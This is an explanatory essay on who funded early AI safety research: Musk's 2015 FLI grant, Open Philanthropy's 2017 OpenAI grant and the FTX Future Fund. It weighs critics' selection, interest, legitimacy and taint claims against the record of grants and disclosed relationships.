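# Scrutiny of AI safety's funding sources, from Musk's 2015 grant to the FTX Future Fund

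## AI safety's early donors and what a "follow the money" argument claims

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from people losing control of them. Many of the field's founders worried most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A handful of rich donors paid for much of the early work, and since 2015 critics have cited this funding as a reason to distrust the research or the people who promote it. Three donors come up repeatedly in this "follow the money" argument. Elon Musk paid for the field's first open grant competition in 2015. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gave $30 million to the AI company OpenAI in 2017. The FTX Future Fund gave away money rapidly for about nine months in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

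### The field in 2014

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Almost all work on AI safety then happened at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford think tank Bostrom had founded, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The Berkeley institute followed its own technical programme and paid little attention to deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's leading systems. Together the two institutes spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending on AI safety roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and again to perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

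These totals are rough. They cover groups that explicitly aim to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and leave out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science, such as software verification, that might turn out to matter. The figures for companies are based on conversations with researchers and a guess that each researcher cost an employer $300,000 a year. Even if the estimates were off by a factor of two, the field's spending would still be small compared with individual donations. Musk's pledge of $10 million in January 2015 was more than five times what the whole field had spent the year before, and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was more than four times the estimate for 2016.

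### Who the donors were

Two of the three donors came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and time can do the most good. An explainer in The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save strangers abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which rates charities by what they achieve. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to fighting global poverty.

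Some in the movement then adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have a strong reason to care about human extinction, since it would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones. Because of this reasoning, a movement that had started with poverty began to fund AI safety.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and the couple supply most of the money. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving because it wanted to advise other donors as well. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, according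 to Coefficient Giving (2025).

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, received Musk's donation and passed the money on to researchers. One of its co-founders, Jaan Tallinn, has also given to both organisations that made up the field in 2014, and Musk has funded Bostrom's institute too, as Fortune (2020) reported. FLI ran on volunteers in 2015. According to its *Finances* page, it spent $46 million in 2025, and its largest donor "by far" is now the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a major gift in 2021. FLI now refuses money from any AI company, including Musk's.

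Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaking fund within his FTX Foundation. Three of his associates also contributed. When it launched in February 2022, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle manage $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). MacAskill was on its four-person team. As FTX collapsed that November, the team resigned in an open letter and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its committed grants (Fortune, 2022). In 2024, a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

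### How the money moved

The donors gave money in different ways. In an open call, or request for proposals, researchers compete for grants on topics that the funder has announced. In regranting, the donor gives selected individuals a budget to make grants on the donor's behalf. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was a single large gift that came with a seat on OpenAI's board. Some of the money went to field-building, which included fellowships, centres, conferences, prizes and career support meant to create a research field where there had hardly been one.

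| Donor and year | Sum promised | Sum paid, where known | Instrument | Who chose the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, through FLI, 2015 | $10M | About $6M budgeted for the 2015 call; $2M awarded in a 2018 call | Open call | A review panel that FLI convened (2015) |
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | $30M over three years | $30M | Grant with a board seat | Open Philanthropy's staff, after OpenAI had approached them |
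| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | At least $100M in the first year | About $132M awarded by June 2022, some $20M of it for AI; sum paid out unclear | Regranting, open call, staff-led grants, prizes | The fund's staff and more than 100 regrantors |

The sums are not quite comparable. Musk pledged $10 million, which FLI spent in stages, and the 2018 call drew on the same pledge (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Two of the three donors, Musk and Open Philanthropy, funded the first call. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that FLI announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that because it had followed the competition closely and thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

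Open Philanthropy (2017) planned to pay OpenAI the $30 million at $10 million a year, and Forbes India later reported that the full sum had been given. The FTX figure is the least certain because it counts grants and investments that the fund had committed to, whether or not it had paid them. Fortune (2022) reported that the status of all these commitments was unclear a few days after the resignations. Recipients might also lose money they had already received, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments made before the bankruptcy, a process known as clawback.

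The last column also omits much of how the Future Fund chose its grants. Across all causes, the fund's own staff sourced grants worth about $73 million of the $132 million, outside both the open call and the regranting programme. In AI, by contrast, regrantors accounted for $11 million of the $20 million, according to figures the FTX Future Fund (2022) published in June. Staff still screened the regrantors' choices, mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest. Whether Bankman-Fried's fund "chose" a given AI researcher therefore depends on which part of the fund the money came through.

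### Four claims

A critic who points to the donors may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The selection claim is that donors shape the field by deciding which questions and people get funded. The day after Musk's gift, The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) reported that the money would go to "like-minded researchers" around the world. Funders make a friendlier version of the claim themselves, and Coefficient Giving now takes credit for having "jumpstarted" the field from 2015. The claim doesn't depend on donors having bad motives, since a sincere donor with narrow tastes could still skew a small field considerably.

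The selection claim requires some knowledge of what would have happened without the money, which a low success rate doesn't provide. In FLI's 2018 call, 181 teams asked for a total of $47 million and FLI awarded $2 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), so almost all applicants would have been rejected whatever the judges preferred. A critic would have to compare the rejected proposals with the successful ones, then find out whether the rejected applicants got money elsewhere or gave up on the subject. Outsiders cannot do this for the 2015 call, because Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals. Its staff, who had seen them, thought it very unlikely that the call would have funded the extra projects without Open Philanthropy's grant, but fairly likely that some of the successful projects would have found another funder.

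In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015), Musk explained his grant by saying that leading AI researchers had called safety important and he agreed with them. Bostrom's writing had also influenced him. If the researchers persuaded Musk, some of the agreement between them existed before the grant. This doesn't refute the claim, since a donor persuaded by one group may then fund only that group.

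The interest claim is that donors fund the agenda because it serves their own financial or political interests. Moskovitz, for example, invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million. Tuna told Forbes India that they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The other two donors' motives can be questioned in the same way, since Musk helped to create OpenAI in 2015 and Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic.

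To support the interest claim, a critic would need to know what the donor owned or was planning when the grant was made, and how the funded work would raise the value of those holdings. One possible mechanism is regulation that the donor's company can afford to obey but its smaller rivals cannot. Dates alone rule out some versions of the claim, since the grant to OpenAI came four years before the Anthropic investment. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. The critic would also have to show that the donor would have funded something else without the holdings. This is the hardest part to establish, because a person who believes AI is both dangerous and important may well invest in it and fund safety research for the same reason.

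The legitimacy claim is that donors and recipients trade money for prestige, so that a grant makes one side or the other look respectable. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, namely "mutual validation". This is an argument by elimination, so it depends heavily on the premise that OpenAI did not much need the money.

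One reason Open Philanthropy gave for working closely with a leading AI company was that such companies could raise the "profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk". This is narrower than Hoffman's charge because it concerns the reputation of safety research, not of OpenAI. Stated reasons like this are good evidence of what a funder hoped to gain. To show that the grant actually brought anyone prestige, a critic would have to find recruits, journalists, officials or other donors who trusted OpenAI or Open Philanthropy more because of it.

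The taint claim is that a donor's wrongdoing discredits the cause the donor funded. Effective altruism got "a lot of unwanted attention", as Forbes India put it, because of its ties to Bankman-Fried. His wrongdoing is easier to prove than the link the claim needs between the fraud and the cause. That link could lie in the recipients' conduct, if the people who took the money or gave it out knew about the fraud or ignored warnings of it. It could also lie in the movement's ideas. At 20, Bankman-Fried had set out to "earn to give", that is, to make as much money as he could in order to donate it, and a critic might argue that this way of thinking made fraud easier to excuse. Showing that would take evidence about how he actually made his decisions. Either link could damage the movement badly, but would leave open whether a particular piece of AI research is correct, because other researchers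 can check an experiment or a proof whoever funded it.

The funding critique developed alongside the distraction critique, the objection that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The two often appear together, but the distraction critique is about what the field studies, and it would apply equally if taxpayers had funded all of the work.

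## Musk's 2015 grant: how the first open call worked and what critics said

Musk's gift came out of a three-day conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference, and 79 people took part. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists three results: an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", a document setting out research priorities, and Musk's promise of $10 million for such research. More than 8,600 people had signed the letter by the end of the year. Kumar reported that the signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

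Musk was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn had co-founded and which helped to organise the conference, as CSER (2015) mentioned when it welcomed the gift. Open Philanthropy's staff also attended the conference, in Puerto Rico. They had paused their own study of AI risk when they heard about it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and in March they made the subject a priority. Both funders of the first open call had therefore attended the same meeting, paid for by a third donor, before they decided to give money, so it is hard to say who persuaded whom.

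### The request for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its request for proposals on 22 January, a week after it announced the pledge (*Grants Timeline*, 2015). It offered about $6 million of Musk's money in two categories. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would fund small teams for up to three years, and centre grants of up to $1.5 million would set up research centres on AI policy and forecasting. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on education and on law, ethics and economics (*Grants RFP Overview*, 2015).

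To be eligible, research had to make AI more robust or more beneficial, not just more capable. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", although a near-term problem could qualify if solving it looked like a first step. FLI also wanted projects that ordinary funders would probably turn down. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation, and vice versa. FLI warned in its question-and-answer page, *An International Request for Proposals*, that it would reject "fishing for money", meaning relabelling an existing research programme to fit the call.

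These rules are good evidence for the selection claim, because FLI wrote them to draw researchers towards questions they might not otherwise have studied. The rules didn't require anyone to believe that superintelligence was near or to reach a particular conclusion.

Applicants for project grants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March. A panel assembled by FLI screened the summaries and invited some applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards. FLI said there were 16 reviewers, mostly professors and some industry experts, and kept their names secret, as scientific funders usually do. Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. FLI chose 37, about one in eight, and gave them roughly 7% of the total requested.

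### Open Philanthropy's part in the choice

Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 was about 17% of the $7 million that FLI announced. Its staff described their role in unusual detail in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Howie Lempel, who was responsible for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, partly so FLI could plan the second round.

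Open Philanthropy's representatives then attended the final panel meeting, where they focused on the proposals whose funding depended on how much they gave. They decided to give enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. The average project grant was about $149,000, so the extra money could fund roughly eight projects. Open Philanthropy therefore had the most influence over borderline proposals, though it also gave FLI its impressions of how the call was going and what applicants thought of it.

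A condition on Musk's money affected which projects could win, though neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy described him as picking them. FLI had to spend the $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would draw only on the first year's $2 million, so FLI could not have spent the whole sum if it funded any short projects. Open Philanthropy's money had no such condition and could fill the gap. Its staff also suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

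The same write-up lists connections between Open Philanthropy's staff and the people they were helping to judge. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to fund the call, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who helped run it. Beckstead was also a research associate at the institute and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, on whose behalf applicants submitted two proposals. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Two more proposals came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose former director by then worked for GiveWell.

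Open Philanthropy's staff thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. Their opinion has some value because they had seen the rejected proposals. But they were also funding some of the winners and knew several of them socially, so their opinion is a poor substitute for an independent review.

Open Philanthropy's staff had reservations about FLI. It was raising money from Open Philanthropy while also advising it on which proposals to fund, so it had a reason to make the applications look good. FLI had polled its reviewers to estimate how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but when Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the estimate had led them to expect. They also felt that FLI had sometimes failed to point out problems,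 although it did share all the proposals and the panel's written reports.

Another reservation was about small budgets. FLI told finalists by email that it expected $250,000 projects to succeed much more often than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 projects to do better still. It added, "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". Of the 32 project grants, 29 were for $250,000 or less, and the largest was well below the $500,000 mentioned in the request for proposals.

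Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the rounds. Open Philanthropy's staff suspected that the pressure was to blame, perhaps because long applications for modest sums weren't worth the trouble. They had no chance to ask the applicants, so this explanation is a guess. The withdrawals may also partly explain why few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning, which later became the basis of the systems that the field now worries about most. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions it. If the staff's guess is right, the call's most important bias came from the size of the grants and had little to do with Musk's opinions.

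### What the 37 grants paid for

The awards covered much more than superintelligence, as a sample from FLI's 2015 list shows.

| Topic | Lead researcher | Project | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Stuart Russell, Berkeley | How machines can learn and act on human values | $342,727 |
| Superintelligence | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
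| Explanation | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Getting complex AI systems to explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Robustness | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Detecting situations that a system wasn't built for | $200,000 |
| Autonomous weapons | Heather Roff, Denver | Keeping weapons under "meaningful human control" | $136,918 |
| Economics | Michael Webb, Stanford | Managing the transition to an economy with AI | $76,318 |
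| Policy centre | Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |

The prediction in The Christian Science Monitor that Musk's money would go to "like-minded researchers" was partly right. FLI's individual awards add up to $6.7 million, slightly less than the total it announced. Bostrom's centre received 22% of the $6.7 million, and MIRI received two grants. These two institutes had been almost the whole field in 2014, and their people led projects worth $1.8 million, or 27% of the money awarded. Most of the rest went to university researchers, many in established areas such as software verification, machine learning and economics.

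The published work was just as mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees. In one, which came out of Bostrom's grant and had a co-author at DeepMind, Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau described how to train a system so that it doesn't learn to take human interruptions into account. Another is a mathematical analysis of hash functions, a standard tool in computer science, and someone who dismissed existential risk could have written it.

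The selection claim is true of the call in a modest sense. Musk and FLI chose safety as the subject and gave priority to problems that would last as AI improved. Within that subject they left a lot of room for disagreement, and Open Philanthropy's staff said they wanted a broad range of approaches because nobody yet knew which research would matter.

The three largest awards went to Bostrom, Russell and Francesca Rossi, all members of FLI's own scientific advisory board. Rossi received $275,000 to study ethical rules for collective decisions. The Christian Science Monitor had identified Bostrom as a board member in January 2015, and *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) had named Russell and Rossi. The projects the three led received nearly a third of the money.

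All three were obvious candidates who might well have won under any panel. Bostrom ran one of the field's two existing institutes, Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. But FLI kept its reviewers anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how close the reviewers were to the board.

How much a grant could influence its recipient also varied. Dietterich was a senior professor with a long career behind him. AI Impacts, a small forecasting project at MIRI, received $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, FHI. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this was enough for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. She added, "We are big fans of FHI and FLI". A project that small would have found it much harder than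 Dietterich to carry on without donors who shared its concerns.

### How much of the $10 million FLI paid out

FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on the research grants, and $2.6 million in 2016, 84% of it on AI research projects. Research received about $4.8 million in the first two years. Most of these payments were first instalments, and FLI expected to keep paying many of the teams for another year or two. The figures combine Musk's money with Open Philanthropy's, so they don't show how much of his pledge FLI had paid out by then.

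Musk's money funded about $5.8 million of the $7 million in grants announced in 2015, and Open Philanthropy funded the rest. FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million of his pledge on whichever areas looked most promising, and it awarded $2 million in the 2018 call. By a rough estimate, the two calls account for $7.8 million of his $10 million pledge. Researchers may have received less, because FLI reviewed multi-year grants annually and had warned that it would probably reduce some and end others.

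FLI recommended the grants, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid them from a donor-advised fund, an account whose donor advises the foundation on where to give the money. Calculating an exact total for Musk's money would require that fund's records as well as FLI's.

### Robots, rich weirdos and the researchers' reply

Most early press coverage was about whether the idea was silly. The Christian Science Monitor, in a report with "robot uprising" in its headline, said that Musk had given $10 million to help save the world, "or so he thinks". It assured readers that FLI "isn't just some social club for rich weirdos", because Stephen Hawking and the actor Morgan Freeman were on its advisory board. When FLI announced the awards in July, Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) said they were meant to keep AI from "going down Skynet's path",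 a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was FLI's president, complained that such scenarios distracted people from the real issues.

The jokes were partly about Musk, but these reporters didn't suggest that he had a financial motive. In Fortune's *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, Vanian (2015) described a funded project on who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Musk ran a car company, so a critic might have asked whether he stood to gain from the answer, but Vanian treated the grants as another of Musk's "far-out projects". Musk's connection with FLI drew more hostile attention in 2023, after FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

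Several well-known academics welcomed the money. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers. He said the field had begun with problems in which everything was known, such as chess, and had then learned to handle uncertainty using probabilities. His grant would let him study the "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers hadn't anticipated. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international research funding. Dietterich and Veloso also joined Tegmark to discuss the programme on American public radio, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

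These people had just received grants, so their enthusiasm isn't surprising. Still, Dietterich was describing an ordinary scientific problem that other researchers could assess. Rossi's remark also supports a mild form of the selection claim, since she implied that the usual funders had been neglecting this work and that a private donor had changed what researchers could do, which she welcomed.

### Matthews on effective altruism's turn to AI

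Dylan Matthews, a Vox columnist who sympathised with effective altruism, was more worried by the movement's priorities than by Musk's donation. After attending its conference at Google's Mountain View campus, which began at the end of July 2015, he wrote in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that the movement was becoming "more and more about funding computer science research" to prevent an AI apocalypse. Members of the movement quoted him in a reply, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, and thought his criticisms deserved to be taken seriously.

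One of Matthews's two main objections was about arithmetic. People at the conference told him that as many as 10^52 people might live in the future if humanity survived, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would do more good than ending poverty. The expected number of lives saved is the number of future people multiplied by the reduction in risk, so a reduction of one part in 10^30 would be worth 10^22 lives, more than a trillion times the number of people alive today. Matthews replied that this logic could defend "just about anything", in a passage that *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reproduces. The numbers are so large that any project with some imaginable effect on extinction would beat any project without one, and nobody can measure probabilities that small.

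MIRI answered that Matthews had misunderstood the case for its work. It thought serious harm from AI was fairly likely, so its case didn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number. This answers the arithmetic well if the risk is substantial, which was the point in dispute. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* likewise objected that he had got some facts wrong and hadn't read enough of the background.

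Neither answer addresses Matthews's other objection, about who belonged to the movement. He wrote that its ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members", a phrase quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). Most of the people at the conference were white men who worked in technology, and they had concluded that the best way to help the world was to fund more computer science. This objection resembles both the selection claim and the interest claim, but it concerns a social group's habits of thought, so Matthews didn't need to show that any donor would make money from the research.

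Open Philanthropy's write-up of the FLI grant, published the same month, would have helped his case. It showed that a funder close to effective altruism was putting more than $1 million into AI safety, and it acknowledged that many people in the movement had "social or professional connections" with one another. But it would also have complicated his account of the funding, since most of the funded researchers were ordinary academics.

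### The Luddite Award

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, which it gives for opposing technological progress. ITIF (2015) named Musk and Hawking among them. In January, ITIF (2016) announced that they had beaten nine other nominees with 27% of a public online vote.

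ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, criticized Musk's warnings about AI but praised his funding of research. He found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk did, "including research to ensure that AI is safe". He objected to talk of "summoning the demon" because he thought it would frighten the public and politicians into cutting support and funding for AI research.

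Russell and Tegmark replied that managing the effects of powerful technology "is not Luddism, but common sense". In *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*, they described the people ITIF had attacked as expert scientists and engineers making reasoned technical arguments. Both had a stake in the dispute, since Tegmark ran FLI and Russell held its largest project grant. But Atkinson hadn't accused anyone of changing their views for money, so they had no reason to defend the funding.

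### Crawford and the "white guy problem"

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence from Musk, Bostrom and others had "attracted millions of dollars" and led to a multitude of conferences. She called this a distraction from the sexism, racism and other discrimination that companies and public bodies were already building into their algorithms. In closing lines quoted by Boing Boing, she said the loudest voices belonged to "affluent white men", for whom perhaps the biggest threat was a machine that could become an "apex predator", while people who already faced bias had more immediate problems.

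In Crawford's account, the money followed the warnings, which is the reverse of the selection claim. She mentioned the millions to show how much attention the subject was getting, and attributed that attention to the social position of the people giving the warnings. She targeted Musk because he was rich, white and loud, and his grant was a small part of her argument. In October she and Ryan Calo repeated the distraction critique for scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), published in *Nature*.

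FLI's award list gives her some support. None of the 37 titles mentions discrimination or bias, though several projects dealt with fairly immediate subjects such as weapons, jobs and legal liability. It is harder to show that the grants took anything away from research on discrimination. Musk offered his money specifically for AI safety, and FLI tried to avoid projects that ordinary science funders would support. Any loss was more likely in attention, if researchers, journalists or officials spent time on superintelligence that they would otherwise have spent on biased algorithms.

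## Open Philanthropy's 2017 OpenAI grant: money for a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it was recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, and that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a small non-profit, founded at the end of 2015, that spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. The grant was about 25 times as large as Open Philanthropy's contribution to the 2015 call.

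### The terms

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal. The $30 million was general support, so OpenAI didn't have to spend it on safety. As part of the deal, Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions.

On these visits, Karnofsky expected to argue that OpenAI should study alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend) as far as there was promising work to do, analyse future policy problems in depth, and concentrate on high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to introduce OpenAI to groups that worried about AI risk, such as Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which it also funded.

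### The published case for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected "the primary benefits of this grant to stem from our partnership with OpenAI". It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant depended on getting a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation outside universities and government that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan well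 more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a relationship that would help it react to events rather than a bet on one line of research.

The two organisations had not always agreed. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce risk, or might increase it if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI, though it expected some to appear later.

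Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people. Hoffman found that it was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. A commenter under his post recalled people on Hacker News, a technology forum, complaining that MIRI had received only a sixtieth as much, which would be about $500,000. One reason for the gap was that Open Philanthropy disliked providing too large a share of any organisation's budget. Unlike a small safety group, OpenAI had enough other funding to take a large grant without depending on Open Philanthropy.

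If Hoffman's count was right, Open Philanthropy had put more money into its relationship with one AI developer than into all the other AI safety work it supported. This is good evidence for the selection claim, because one funder's theory about where influence would lie determined where most of its AI safety money went. Outsiders could examine only part of that theory. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" about the size of the grant.

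### The relationships that Open Philanthropy disclosed

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy published all of this in its write-up of the grant, under the heading "Relationship disclosures".

Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the advice of its technical advisers, and it consulted its advisers again while it was considering the grant. It didn't say whether it asked Amodei and Christiano, two advisers who worked at OpenAI. If it did, they helped judge whether their own employer was a good recipient. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the write-up before Open Philanthropy published it.

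Very few people in 2017 knew much about both advanced AI and its possible dangers, and many of them knew one another. A funder that avoided all its friends would have lost much of the available expertise. Open Philanthropy counted the "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier. But these friendships could also have led Karnofsky to trust OpenAI more than a stranger would have.

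Critics of the grant still quote this disclosure, which lets readers take the possible bias into account and answers any charge that Open Philanthropy hid the connections. But disclosure doesn't remove any bias, and a reader who knows that Karnofsky's future brother-in-law worked at OpenAI still can't tell what someone without that connection would have decided.

Open Philanthropy later adopted a different procedure for conflicts of interest. According to the policy summary on its website, staff who investigate grants must list their relatives, partners, close friends and other relevant connections, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle each serious conflict. It may require the person to tell the others who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the investigation. Open Philanthropy didn't report an independent review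 or a withdrawal in 2017, though it did discuss the grant with other AI labs and with safety organisations.

Karnofsky has since discussed his own conflicts of interest. By 2025 he was working at Anthropic, the AI company that Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Rob Wiblin asked him whether the family's large financial stake might distort his judgement. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate" and said listeners shouldn't simply trust him, but should check whether his arguments made sense and consider what might be biasing him. Wiblin pointed out that outsiders often lack the information to do this. Readers of the 2017 write-up had the same difficulty, since they knew about the relationships but not the funder's full reasoning.

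### Hoffman's argument about endorsement

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got its board seat cheaply, since its $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman disagreed in April 2017. He argued that if OpenAI would hardly notice the money, what it really got was the support of a leading funder of AI safety, which would make it look like a serious safety project. On this view, Open Philanthropy had given up a lot for the seat, because it had put its reputation behind OpenAI.

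Readers raised several objections in the comments. The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone who linked the two organisations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval when it already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. She also offered other explanations that fitted the facts. For example, OpenAI might have been happy to give Karnofsky a seat for free but charged for it to make it easier to turn other organisations away. Or Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found nobody else who could use that much.

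Hoffman thought the story about turning others away was probably mostly true and consistent with his account. He rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy simply had money to spend, because it had written that the partnership was the main point. He wanted to argue from the funder's stated reasons, since a sympathetic reader can invent a good hidden motive for almost any decision.

Another commenter knew of nobody who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was thinking about newcomers who would arrive a year later. They would see the same respected funder supporting both OpenAI and MIRI, hear no public criticism of OpenAI from the funder or MIRI, and assume that the experts agreed.

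Another objection was that the $1 billion had only been pledged, so $30 million could have been a large part of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman replied that if the money was trivial to OpenAI, then OpenAI was getting an endorsement, and if it was substantial, then Open Philanthropy had greatly expanded an organisation that, in his view, was making AI more dangerous.

Later figures suggest that the grant was substantial for OpenAI. OpenAI says Musk donated $38 million before he left the board in 2018, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). Open Philanthropy had promised nearly 80% as much. Fortune (2026) reported from the non-profit's tax filings that its expenses were $51 million in 2018, so a payment of $10 million a year would have covered about a fifth of them.

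This undermines Hoffman's argument by elimination, though OpenAI may still have valued the endorsement as well as the cash. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main donors, later described OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not". If he remembered this correctly, Altman wanted the association but didn't badly need the money. That would also make it more plausible that OpenAI might have offered the seat for free, as Aceso Under Glass guessed.

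### The for-profit arm and the effect of the money

In 2019, two years into the three-year grant, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. The non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support of the non-profit, but most of the non-profit's activity moved into the new company before the grant ended.

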